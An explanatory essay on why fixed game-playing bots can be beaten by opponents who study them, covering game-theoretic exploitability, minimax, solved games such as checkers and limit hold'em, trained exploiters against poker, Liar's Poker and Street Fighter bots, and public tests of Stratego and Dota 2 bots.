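# Why game bots lose to strategies they were not designed for, and what this implies for deployed AI

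## Fixed strategies and the argument that a bot must handle everything

Game bots, which are programs that play games, have reached expert level or better at backgammon, chess, Go, poker and several video games. Most bots do not change after release, but their opponents keep learning. They replay the bots' games, compare notes and look for strategies that the bots handle badly. This difference is the basis for an argument that a good record against ordinary opponents is not enough, and that a bot has to hold up against every strategy anyone could try. Many other AI systems are in a similar position, since strangers can probe them for as long as they like.

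### Games, strategies and best responses

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies, which is a number measuring how well that player did. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the standard formal definition. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one side gains, the other loses.

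In game theory, a strategy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation the game can produce, including situations that hardly ever come up. *When to Hold ’Em* (Parsons, Tingley and Zajdela, 2021) explains this by asking each player to write a computer program that will play in the player's place. The program is the player's strategy, so a bot is a strategy. The rule may also include chance. A player who always does the same thing in the same situation has a pure strategy, and one who sometimes leaves the choice to a coin or a die has a mixed strategy.

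Parsons and colleagues use a small game they call dice poker. Two players each put a dollar in the pot and roll a hidden die. The first player may bet another dollar or pass. After a bet, the second player can match it or fold, and if nobody folds, the higher number wins. A sensible-looking rule for the first player is to bet on 4, 5 and 6. An opponent who knows the rule will fold with 4 or less and match the bet with 5 or 6, and the first player then loses, on average, a thirty-sixth of a dollar per hand. The first player would have broken even by never betting. The opponent's reply is a best response, the strategy that does best against a particular opposing strategy.

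Two strategies form an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium, provided the players may choose among those strategies at random. The value of the game is the average result each side can secure whatever the other does. In dice poker, the first player's equilibrium strategy is to always bet with a 5 or 6 and to bluff with a 1 two thirds of the time. The second player always matches a bet with a 4 or higher, and matches with a 3 two thirds of the time. The second player loses about nine cents a hand on average, and no other strategy can reduce that loss if the first player keeps to the equilibrium strategy.

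Few strong bots today use a strategy that a person wrote down as rules. Many learn one by self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an account of a StarCraft bot, traces the method back to a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992. Programs for board games usually add tree search, which means that before each move they examine positions that could follow and pick the move that leads to the best outcome. Go programs usually measure search in visits, the number of positions examined before a move, and more visits mean stronger play. The amount of search affects which move the program picks, so the same neural network is, strictly speaking, a different strategy at 100 visits than at 10,000.

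### A game with three openings

Players of StarCraft, a video game in which each side builds both an economy and an army, often sort their opening plans into attacking early, putting everything into economic growth, and building defences. In *Designing Strategy*, the game designer Burgun describes these as a triangle in which the early attack beats economic growth, economic growth beats defences, and defences beat the early attack. The table below gives the row player's payoffs in a game with this structure. Both players choose an opening at the same time, and the other player's payoff is the same number with the sign reversed.

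| | Opponent: Rush | Opponent: Expand | Opponent: Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rush** | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| **Expand** | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| **Defend** | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Rush against Expand is worth two points because the attack arrives before the expanding player has an army. The other two advantages are smaller. Every row contains a negative number, so a player who always chooses the same opening can be beaten by any opponent who picks the right counter. A player can avoid this by mixing openings. Someone who plays Rush a quarter of the time, Expand a quarter and Defend half averages exactly zero, the value of this game, against each opening and therefore against any mixture of them.

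A player called Vetiton drew up a similar table in *Starcraft Openings and Game Theory* (2014), a guide on the forum Team Liquid. Its payoffs are somewhat different, and so is its equilibrium mixture, but Vetiton adds that the exact strengths matter less than how the openings interact. Readers reasonably objected that real openings do not fall neatly into three boxes. Burgun likewise treats an early attack as a family of strategies, which a player can follow to a greater or lesser degree, and notes that StarCraft players send out scouts to learn what the other side is doing. The three-opening game leaves all of that out but keeps the circle. A circle can also appear between complete programs. *Rock, Paper, StarCraft* (Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of strategy as a game itself, with whole tournament bots as the options.

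### The argument in five premises

The case against relying on ordinary good performance runs as follows.

1. The bot's strategy is fixed at release.
2. Players can observe it many times and share what they learn.
3. In rich games, every practical bot has some strategy that beats it.
4. Finding one such strategy costs less than closing all of them.
5. The winning strategy need not be any good against anyone else.

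Therefore, performance against expected opponents does not protect the bot.

A fixed strategy does not change in response to who is playing or how earlier games went, but it can still be flexible within a game. A fixed StarCraft bot may scout, react to what it finds and choose its opening at random, but it cannot take into account that its opponent has won the last forty games with the same trick. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023), a study of attacks on Go programs, assumes that the program under attack is fixed, and regards this as the common case for a trained neural network that its developers release and do not update.

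Observing a bot is more useful to its opponents when its strategy is fixed. *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker* (Billings, 2006) describes how a strong human can methodically try one option after another against a poker bot that ignores how its opponent plays, because the bot never exploits the predictable play this involves. Whatever the human learns remains true in later games and for other players. Players see only the bot's actions, however, and have to infer the rule behind them. This takes many games if the rule includes chance, and in poker a player who folds does not show the cards. These limits mostly disappear when people can run their own copy of the bot. Wang and colleagues give their attacker this kind of access, so it can feed the network any position and read the output, but it cannot see the network's internal numbers.

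Game theory alone does not show that every practical bot has some strategy that beats it. In fact, the minimax theorem implies that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that, on average, achieves at least the value of the game against any opponent. For the three openings, one can write that strategy in one line. But Go has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible states, and nobody can compute perfect play for it, so Wang and colleagues infer that any Go program they attack "must have weak spots". The inference is reasonable, but those weak spots could lie in positions that no opponent can bring about, or be errors too small to change who wins. Only evidence from the game in question can show whether an opponent can reach a bot's weak spots and win by exploiting them.

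The claim that defending takes more effort than attacking has a long history in computer security. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) calls it the Fortification Principle: a defender must block every line of attack, while an attacker needs only one. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes this as a search problem for the attacker and a coverage problem for the defender. In games, the attacker also has a more specific advantage. Once every player but one has a fixed strategy, the game becomes a one-player problem for the remaining player, as Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. The fixed opponents are then part of the environment, like dice, and standard methods for training a single program apply. The bot's designer, by contrast, had to prepare for opponents who might do anything.

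Still, the imbalance between attackers and defenders may not always hold. *Gaming security by obscurity* cites the principle in order to question it, and the Cloud Security Alliance allows that the mathematics may eventually favour defenders. In games, Wang and colleagues point out that self-play will tend to discover the easy exploits and train the bot out of them, so the remaining ones could be quite hard to find. Whether finding one exploit is easier than defending against all of them therefore depends on the game.

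A strategy that beats a particular bot can be poor in general. In the three-opening game, a player who always chooses Defend beats a bot that always chooses Rush but loses to anyone who chooses Expand. Players of such games cannot be ranked in a single order of strength, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. This pattern is called non-transitivity, and Wang and colleagues make it part of their test for a genuine exploit. The attacker should beat the bot, the bot should beat some ordinary player, and that ordinary player should beat the attacker. Otherwise the attacker may just be a stronger Go program.

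Developers can use narrow strategies of this kind in training. DeepMind trained its StarCraft bot partly against exploiters, programs meant only to beat one particular bot or group of bots. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, notes that these exploiters are not necessarily robust themselves. Narrow strategies are a problem for a bot already on the market because ordinary testing tends to miss them. Developers who want to know how good a bot is will test it against good opponents, and are unlikely to choose a player who loses to most amateurs.

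### From the premises to the conclusion

Suppose that when a bot for the three-opening game is released, 60 per cent of its opponents play Expand, 30 per cent play Rush and 10 per cent play Defend. A bot that always plays Rush will average 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 points a game. Both other openings would lose points on average, so a developer who tests against these opponents would be right to choose Rush. If opponents then learn that the bot always plays Rush and all switch to Defend, the unchanged bot will lose a point in every game.

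The 1.1 points measured average-case performance, against typical opponents, while the lost point measured worst-case performance, against the opponent that does the most damage. *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI* (St-Pierre, Hoock and colleagues, 2016) describes this gap as a form of overfitting, in which a developer who keeps every change that improves results against program X may end up with a bot that is excellent against X but poor against Y.

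Gray and colleagues consider a bot's score among current human players the most important single measure, but they say it does not capture how those players might adapt. They suggest that if a bot is very strong, people may copy its style, and the more people do so, the more others gain by learning to beat that style. Vinyals and colleagues had their bot play humans under an anonymous account to estimate its strength under roughly stable conditions. They similarly caution that this does not directly measure how exploitable the bot is under repeated play.

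Some of the premises matter more than others. If the bot in the example played the equilibrium mixture, the argument would fail, no matter how much its opponents knew or how easily they could search. If the bot kept its weakness but changed its strategy every week, players could still find ways to beat it, but each one might be out of date before it spread.

### Two meanings of "handle"

The claim that a bot must handle every strategy can mean that it should guarantee a minimum result against any opponent, or that it should get the best possible result against each one. These goals require different bots.

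Billings draws this distinction for poker, and warns that the usual name for equilibrium strategies, "optimal", can lead people to confuse the two. An equilibrium strategy is defensive. It secures the value of the game against a perfect opponent, but does not adjust when the actual opponent is imperfect. Billings's example is a player of rock-paper-scissors who has chosen rock a hundred times in a row. The equilibrium strategy still picks each option a third of the time and breaks even on average. A player who wants to win as much as possible chooses paper, and accepts a small risk that the hundred rocks were a trap.

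In the three-opening game, the mixture of a quarter, a quarter and a half averages zero against an opponent who always plays Rush, while switching to Defend earns a point a game. If the opponent then moves to Expand, the player who switched loses a point a game, while the mixture still averages zero. Poker professionals face the same choice, which Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* describes as a central topic of conversation in high-level poker. Vetiton notes that a player can also lean slightly towards the exploit, for a smaller gain and a smaller risk.

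The argument about fixed bots depends only on the guarantee. It concludes that players will find a way to beat the bot, and a bot that merely draws with a foolish opponent has not been beaten. A fixed strategy could not meet the more ambitious demand anyway. The best response to Rush is Defend, to Expand is Rush, and to Defend is Expand, so no single rule chosen in advance is best against all three.

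An equilibrium strategy's guarantee holds for two-player zero-sum games. In games with three or more players, such as the board game Diplomacy, the others can combine against one player, and an equilibrium strategy no longer secures any particular result. Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the guaranteed result can be a loss. The second player in dice poker still loses nine cents a hand when playing perfectly, with a strategy that handles everything the first player could try.

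## Exploitability: how much a fully prepared opponent can win

The exploitability of a strategy is the average payoff that a best response earns against it, minus the value of the game to the player making that response. Suppose a bot plays the strategy s, and u(t, s) stands for the average payoff of an opponent who answers with t. If v is the average the opponent could secure against perfect play, then

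exploitability(s) = max<sub>t</sub> u(t, s) − v

The maximum covers every strategy available to the opponent, including ones that no person would think of. Exploitability therefore measures how much more than v an opponent can expect to win if they know the bot's entire strategy and have worked out the best reply. It is never negative, because the opponent can always choose a strategy that guarantees at least v on average. If it is zero, even an opponent who knows exactly how the bot plays can't expect to win more than v.

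### Worked examples

In the three-opening game, the bot chooses Rush, Expand and Defend with probabilities r, e and d. An opponent who always plays Rush wins two points whenever the bot expands and loses one whenever it defends, for an average of 2e − d. Always playing Expand averages d − 2r, and always playing Defend averages r − e. No mixture of these replies does better than the best single one. The value of the game is zero because both sides have the same options, so the bot's exploitability is the largest of the three averages.

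| Bot's chances (Rush, Expand, Defend) | Opponent plays Rush | Opponent plays Expand | Opponent plays Defend | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 | +0.05 | −0.15 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Always Rush | 0 | −2 | +1 | 1 |
| Always Expand | +2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

A bot that chooses each opening equally often loses a third of a point per game to a fully prepared opponent. Rush gains more from Expand than it loses to Defend, so it is profitable against a bot that expands as often as it defends. Random play therefore protects a bot only if the probabilities fit the payoffs, but a strategy close to the equilibrium is close to safe. The bot that is off by five percentage points on two openings loses only a twentieth of a point per game.

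Dice poker shows why the formula subtracts the value of the game. The first player's sensible-looking rule, betting on 4, 5 and 6, loses 1/36 of a dollar per hand, or about three cents, to a best response. With optimal play, the first player would win about nine cents a hand, so the rule's exploitability is about twelve cents. A first player who never bets breaks even against everyone but still has an exploitability of about nine cents, because optimal play would win that much. Poker researchers usually have the players swap seats, which makes the advantages cancel and sets v to zero.

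### The minimax theorem

The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, comes down to a single equation. If s and t may be mixed strategies, and u is now the payoff to the player choosing s, then

max<sub>s</sub> min<sub>t</sub> u(s, t) = min<sub>t</sub> max<sub>s</sub> u(s, t)

On the left, the player choosing s has to announce it, and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent has to announce t first. The two sides are equal, so a player who chooses the right strategy loses nothing by announcing it. The player announces only the probabilities, and an opponent who also knew how the coin would land would have a real advantage.

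For the three openings, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to check this. Take a quarter of the opponent's average with Rush, a quarter of the average with Expand and half of the average with Defend:

(2e − d)/4 + (d − 2r)/4 + (r − e)/2 = 0

The terms cancel for any probabilities the bot uses, so this weighted average is always zero. The opponent's best reply therefore averages at least zero, and it averages exactly zero only if all three replies do. That requires d to be twice e and also twice r, so the only safe mixture is d = 1/2, e = 1/4 and r = 1/4.

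Opponents cannot exploit a fixed bot that plays the safe strategy, however well they know it, though they may still win a particular game by luck. In games such as checkers and chess, where players take turns and see everything, the safe strategy does not require the bot to choose moves at random.

In two-player zero-sum games, the case against fixed bots therefore applies only where nobody can calculate the safe strategy or approximate it closely enough. Researchers have done one or the other for at least two games that people play seriously.

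### Checkers and limit hold'em

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions. Starting in 1989, the team used dozens of computers on the problem, with some interruptions. They first worked backwards from the end of the game and stored the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces on the board. They then searched forwards from the opening until every line of play they needed reached a position in that database.

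The proof took around 10<sup>14</sup> calculations, far fewer than there are positions. To be safe, a player needs only one good answer to each move the opponent might make, and can ignore positions that the player's own moves rule out. The defender's task in the Fortification Principle is therefore smaller than it sounds when the defender's choices limit which positions can arise. A program that follows the proof has an exploitability of zero, however long its opponents study the proof.

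Poker is harder because the players cannot see each other's cards. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes Cepheus, a program that plays two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, a game with about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> states. Cepheus improved its strategy by playing against itself on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days. The researchers then computed an exact best response to that strategy. It won 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand, so a perfectly prepared opponent would win about a cent a hand if the big blind were ten dollars.

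Bowling and colleagues stopped there and call the game "essentially" solved because no human player could profit noticeably from the exploits that remain. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years would play about 60 million hands. Even after that many, an ideal opponent could not show with 95 per cent confidence that Cepheus was losing, because of the luck of the cards.

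### Why larger games allow only lower bounds

Computing an exact best response means going through every situation that can arise against the bot and, in games with hidden information, keeping a probability for each hidden hand or arrangement the bot might have. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands. Stratego, a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). Small changes to the rules can also make the computation infeasible. Letting players choose their own bet sizes, as in two-player no-limit hold'em, gives the game more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points.

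Researchers can still build an exploiter and measure how much it wins. The amount it averages above v is a lower bound on the bot's exploitability, since the true best response does at least as well. This test gives no upper bound, so if the exploiter loses, the bot may be safe or the exploiter may be weak.

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2017) proposed local best response, a method of exploiting poker bots that takes little computation. The method uses the bot's strategy to update the probability of each hand the bot might hold after every action. It then compares a few options, such as folding, calling or betting certain amounts, assuming that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. This assumption is crude, since a true best response would also plan its later bets, but local best response still won more than three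 big blinds a hand from leading no-limit bots. Against this opponent, the bots would have lost about a quarter as much by folding every hand, which loses three quarters of a big blind a hand.

The same test can also fail to find a weakness. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) used local best response against their own no-limit bot, and local best response lost by more than 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand. DeepStack does not have the large weaknesses of the earlier bots, at least not where a player who looks one bet ahead can find them. The result does not set an upper limit on how much a cleverer exploiter might win.

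Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) built a more general exploiter in *Approximate Exploitability*. It combines tree search with a neural network and treats the bot as part of the environment, so it can learn plans that bring an advantage many moves later. They tested it in several two-player zero-sum games against bots that included programs built like AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go. Training the exploiter takes far more computing than local best response but requires no special knowledge of poker. Wang and colleagues used a related approach to attack the Go program KataGo.

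### Exploiters against Solly and Street Fighter bots

Exploiters often find more weaknesses in a bot than strong human players do. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) describes Solly, a bot for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Each player holds hidden digits, and players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s". When all the other players challenge a bid and the bidder declines to raise it, the players count the digits. The bidder wins one unit from each other player if the bid was right and loses one unit to each if it was wrong.

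Solly learned by self-play, and Dewey and colleagues tested it on a small version of the game in which each player has three digits from 1 to 3. In two-player games at a dollar a unit, Solly won 19 dollars per 100 hands against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model and 9 dollars against the company's o3 reasoning model. It lost 4 dollars per 100 hands to veterans of the Wall Street games of the 1980s and 1990s, but the standard error was 10, too large to show which side was stronger. Against an exploiter trained only to beat Solly, it lost 12 dollars per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3.

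Five human experts played only twenty hands each against Solly, which gave them little time to learn how it played. The exploiter trained for a million steps against a frozen copy of Solly. Its network was small, with three layers of 64 units, and a network with layers four times as large found no better strategy. That makes it somewhat more plausible that the exploiter had found most of Solly's weaknesses, but Dewey and colleagues still regard their figure as a lower bound on how much an opponent could win.

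They relied on this method for practical reasons. The standard exact algorithms for poker go through the whole tree of possible bids. Dewey and colleagues cite work on the related dice game Dudo in which each added die made a round of computation almost a hundred times slower. With seven dice, one round of training for a single pair of rolls took about four and a half days. The three-player version of Solly's small game already has around 10<sup>17</sup> states.

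The exploiters did even better in a fighting game. For a Princeton doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) trained Street Fighter II bots with five methods for two-player games. The methods ranged from simple self-play to a league of bots and exploiters modelled on DeepMind's StarCraft league. A sixth bot had trained only against the game's built-in opponent. Ding then froze each bot and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The exploiters won between 88 and 100 per cent of their games against each bot, whichever side of the screen they played on.

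Ding calls this win rate the bot's exploitability. The definition used here also subtracts the value of the game. Both fighters are the same character, so if the two sides of the screen are equally good, that value is 0.50, because two perfect players would each win half the time. The bots' exploitabilities then lie between 0.38 and the maximum of 0.50. By this measure, most of them were barely better than bots that always lose.

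The league did improve average-case performance. Its best bot on the left side had an Elo rating of 1682, against 1082 for the best one from simple self-play. Elo ratings estimate strength from results, and a gap of 600 points predicts that the higher-rated player will score about 97 per cent. But worst-case performance did not measurably improve. The exploiters beat the league's bot in 94 per cent of games and the self-play bot in 96 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

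However, these bots were not especially strong. Ding notes that the game's built-in opponent could beat most of them, and that people could beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and using well-timed low kicks. The experiments show that good results against other bots gave little protection against exploitation at this level, but not that a much stronger Street Fighter bot would be equally easy to exploit.

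### Why a match record is not a bound

Developers usually present a match against a champion as the main evidence that their bot is strong. In one of the most one-sided recent examples, the Stratego bot Ataraxos played twenty games in 2025 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning fifteen, losing one and drawing four. Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, which learned by self-play and searches ahead before each move. The work appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026, according to a report by MIT's news office, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026).

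The match tested a fixed strategy more seriously than most matches do. Sokota and colleagues told Niemeijer beforehand that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. The games were spread over three weeks so he could prepare between them, and he received a $1,000 fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered the arrangement a large handicap for the bot. Niemeijer had good reason to look for a weakness he could exploit repeatedly, and the results suggest he did not find one.

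Still, an observer can't learn much from twenty games, because strong Stratego play involves a great deal of chance and Ataraxos drew a new starting arrangement at random for every game. The observer might learn that it surrounds its flag with bombs about two thirds of the time, but not much about how it tends to place its 40 pieces in relation to one another. Anyone who wants to continue the search can watch all twenty games in AtaraxosAI's online archive, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*.

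Chance also makes a real exploit hard to recognise. Suppose an opponent in the three-opening game already knows that always playing Rush is the best reply to a bot that chooses its openings equally often. This reply earns a third of a point per game, which is a large advantage, but in about 13 per cent of matches the opponent will not be ahead after twenty games. The expected lead takes 56 games to reach twice its standard error, and about 2,300 games against the bot with an exploitability of 0.05. These figures assume that the opponent already knows the best reply, whereas Niemeijer had to discover his replies as well as test them.

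The usual statistics do not show how exploitable Ataraxos is. If wins and losses had been equally likely, the probability of Ataraxos winning at least fifteen of the sixteen games that were not drawn would have been about 0.00026. Sokota and colleagues report this figure with the caveat that the games were not independent, since Niemeijer could change his approach. Even taken at face value, it rules out only that he was as good as Ataraxos with the strategies he used in those games. In the formula, these strategies are some of an enormous number of possible values of t. Niemeijer scored 15 per cent, counting draws as half, and the value of the game is 50 per cent. The resulting lower bound on exploitability is negative, which adds no information because exploitability can never be below zero.

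DeepNash, an earlier Stratego bot from DeepMind, shows that a strong record can be misleading. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on a website, or 84 per cent, almost the same as the 85 per cent that Ataraxos scored against Niemeijer. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it, including Niemeijer.

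Sokota and colleagues, who have an interest in their own bot comparing well, give several reasons why DeepNash did so well online. Most strong players had left the website by then. Those who remained did not know they were playing a bot, so they had no reason to look for tricks that work only on bots. They also did not know that its strategy was fixed, so they could not tell that a weakness they noticed in one game would still be there in the next. DeepNash's record on the website gave no warning of what happened a year later.

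Ataraxos also beat visitors to the 2025 world championship in 38 of 40 games. A version for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, played 50 games each against three leading players and won every series. The closest was against Niemeijer, who lost 26 to 21 with three draws. He then played another 50 games against a version that used the same starting arrangements and a similar style but also searched ahead. Although he knew more about his opponent by then, he did worse, losing 31 to 14 with five draws.

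All this makes it unlikely that an expert could find a weakness in Ataraxos in a few dozen games. It is weaker evidence that an exploiter trained over millions of games would fail. Sokota and colleagues report neither a trained exploiter nor an estimate of the bot's exploitability. But they have published their code, and training Ataraxos itself cost less than 8,000 dollars, so a determined outsider could probably afford to train an exploiter against it.

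### More players, or payoffs that do not cancel

A coin game shows how an equilibrium strategy loses its guarantee when there are three players. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays a dollar to each of the others. If everyone chooses by tossing a coin, each player breaks even on average and no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

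If two of the players agree always to choose heads, the third, still tossing a coin, is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one dollar a game. The third player's strategy is still part of an equilibrium, but it was safe only if the others did not act together. No other fixed strategy would help, because the pair can always choose whichever side the third player chooses less often. The payoffs still add up to zero, but unlike in a two-player game, one player's loss is not certain to be the gain of a single opponent who would already have been trying to cause it.

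The game has other equilibria, including everyone choosing heads and everyone choosing tails. If a bot that has learned the heads equilibrium plays two opponents who follow the tails equilibrium, it loses two dollars every time, although all three are playing equilibrium strategies. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the game's value, whatever the opponent does.

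The guarantee also fails in two-player games that are not zero-sum. Suppose two people have ten dollars each, and one of them may pay a dollar to destroy all of the other's money. A player who cares only about their own money will not do this, so at equilibrium both keep their ten dollars. But the other player has no defense against someone who is willing to pay. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best reply is also the one that hurts the bot most, so a single number can measure both the opponent's gain and the bot's loss. In this game the two replies differ, so a bot that is safe from opponents who maximize their own payoff may still lose everything to one who wants to hurt it.

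A player in any finite game can still work out a guaranteed minimum by treating all the other players as one hostile opponent, but this minimum may be far below what the player gets at an equilibrium. In the coin game, the minimum is a loss of one dollar, while the player breaks even at equilibrium.

In the three-player version of Liar's Poker, Dewey and colleagues trained one exploiter against two copies of Solly. It won about 0.25 units per round, compared with about one unit against an early version of the bot. Two human experts lost on average to a single Solly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Neither test included two exploiters trained together to beat one Solly, the situation in which an equilibrium strategy would offer the least protection.

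## The advantage of choosing after seeing the opponent's strategy

People who play against a fixed bot have three advantages over its developer. They choose their strategy after the developer has settled on the bot's. They need only one strategy that works, while the developer has to guard against all of them. There are also many players, so one player's discovery can spread to the rest. Choosing second determines how much a player can gain against the bot. The number of players and the sharing of discoveries affect how soon someone achieves that gain and how many others can repeat it.

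### Choosing second

In the three-opening game, the benefit of choosing second depends on the bot's strategy. Knowing that a bot plays the equilibrium mixture doesn't help. Always choosing Rush earns an average of a third of a point per game against a bot that picks each opening equally often, and two points per game against one that always expands. A player who knew nothing about these bots could average zero against all three by playing the equilibrium mixture, so the whole gain comes from knowing the bot's strategy.

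Always rushing earns an average of a third of a point per game against the equal-chances bot, but it loses a full point per game to an opponent who always defends. If the bot's developer could see that the player always rushes and choose again, the developer would pick Defend, and the player would then want to switch to Expand. Whoever chooses last has the advantage, and against a fixed bot the player always chooses last.

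### Searching for one success

In a real game, players can't read the best reply off a table and have to search for it. Suppose each game someone plays against a bot has a chance p of turning up an approach that reliably beats it. The chance that n games turn up at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each game has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a winning approach, a developer who plays 1,000 test games has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. If the public plays 20,000 games after release, the chance that at least one player finds one is about 86 per cent.

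| Chance per game | 1,000 test games | 20,000 public games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

The middle rows are the difficult cases for developers, because testing can find nothing and the public can then find a winning approach. At 1 in 10,000, this is the most likely outcome, with a probability of about 78 per cent. A clean run of 1,000 games offers little reassurance, because at 95 per cent confidence it rules out only chances above about 1 in 330. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to make winning approaches about nineteen times rarer to bring the public's chance of finding one down to 10 per cent.

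The model assumes that the games are independent and equally likely to succeed. Neither assumption is quite true. Players repeat themselves and one another, which lowers the chance of a discovery. If the 20,000 games contain only 2,000 different ideas, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Players also build on near misses, which raises it. If the last 2,000 games follow up a promising lead and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the overall chance rises to 98 per cent.

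A less obvious problem is that all the games are against the same bot. Suppose half of all bots have no weakness that a player could find, and the other half have one that turns up once in 5,000 games. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that players find a weakness in 20,000 public games is now only 49 per cent, and more games can't raise it above 50 per cent. A long public record without a reliable exploit is therefore some evidence that a bot has no weakness that a player could find.

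The developer can also test the bot with a trained exploiter instead of random games. An exploiter searches far more efficiently than a person, so the developer may find more in a day than the public does in a year. The comparison in the table is fair only if both sides search the same way.

Sharing has a different effect, because it gives a winning approach to players who didn't find it themselves. Suppose 2,000 players each play ten games, with a 1 in 10,000 chance per game of finding a winning approach. Each player has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one, so on average two will. Only those two can use it against the bot until one of them posts a video, and then everyone who watches can too. Players can also pool what they observe. It takes about 56 games to tell that always rushing the equal-chances bot is profitable, and 56 players could play one each and report the results.

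### Two Dota bots meet the public

OpenAI has run this kind of search twice, with different results. Both bots played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight to destroy a building in each other's base. The first bot, in August 2017, played one against one. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), successive versions of it beat three leading professionals, Arteezy (10–0), Sumail (6–0) and Dendi (2–0), within three days, and Sumail called it unbeatable.

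OpenAI then set the bot up at an event where visitors played more than 1,000 games against it and could try anything they liked. They found three kinds of exploit. In one, the player lured the computer-controlled soldiers that march along the bot's path into chasing the player around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell. In another, the player bought two cheap items that gave a large speed advantage at the start, which was enough for an early kill. In the third, the player hit the bot with three to five spells in quick succession. OpenAI notes that this took a lot of skill, though several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it. For comparison, 58 per cent of players were rated below 3,000.

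The professionals had mostly tried to play well, while the visitors tried to win by any means, and that difference probably mattered as much as the number of games. Pajkatt, the professional who had won a game against the bot earlier that week, also used a tactic it had never faced in training, which was to buy an item unusually early.

Its successor, OpenAI Five, played the five-against-five game and beat the world champion team, OG, in two straight games in April 2019. OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that the earlier bot had been exploitable and announced a public test, called Arena, to find out how exploitable the new one was. For 78 hours, anyone could register and play.

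OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4 per cent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Packt Hub reports that humans abandoned 3,140 of the games the bot won. Excluding those games lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0 per cent (4,075 of 4,117), but nearly halves the number of serious attempts to beat the bot.

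GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the bot first lost after 459 games, a little over six hours in. In all, 115 players beat it, so there were at least 23 different winning teams. Four teams won two games in a row, three won three, and one won ten. Teams that won at least once won 24 per cent of their games, so most of them could not beat the bot reliably.

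One team beat the bot ten times, and since the bot lost about one completed game in a hundred, this was very unlikely to be luck. The team could have been very strong or could have found a reusable trick, but other evidence points towards strength. The players who beat the bot had an average rating of 6,500. The first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional side from Thailand, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*.

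The Arena result carries more weight because players shared what they learned about the bot. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together to list the bot's weaknesses, and that nobody found "easy-to-execute exploits" of the sort that affect hand-programmed bots. Brockman had an interest in saying so, but the win and loss totals support his claim. If someone had found a simple trick in the first hours, thousands of players would have had about three days to copy it, and the bot would have lost many more than 42 games.

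But Arena lasted only three days, and players spent an average of two and a half hours each with the bot. OpenAI then retired it as a competitor, so nobody could keep working on a promising idea. The game was also limited to 17 of more than 100 heroes and left out some of the abilities that create extra units to control. Each restriction removed strategies that players might otherwise have tried. Arena is good evidence that the bot had no simple exploit that many players could find in a weekend, but it doesn't show what a dedicated group could have done in a year.

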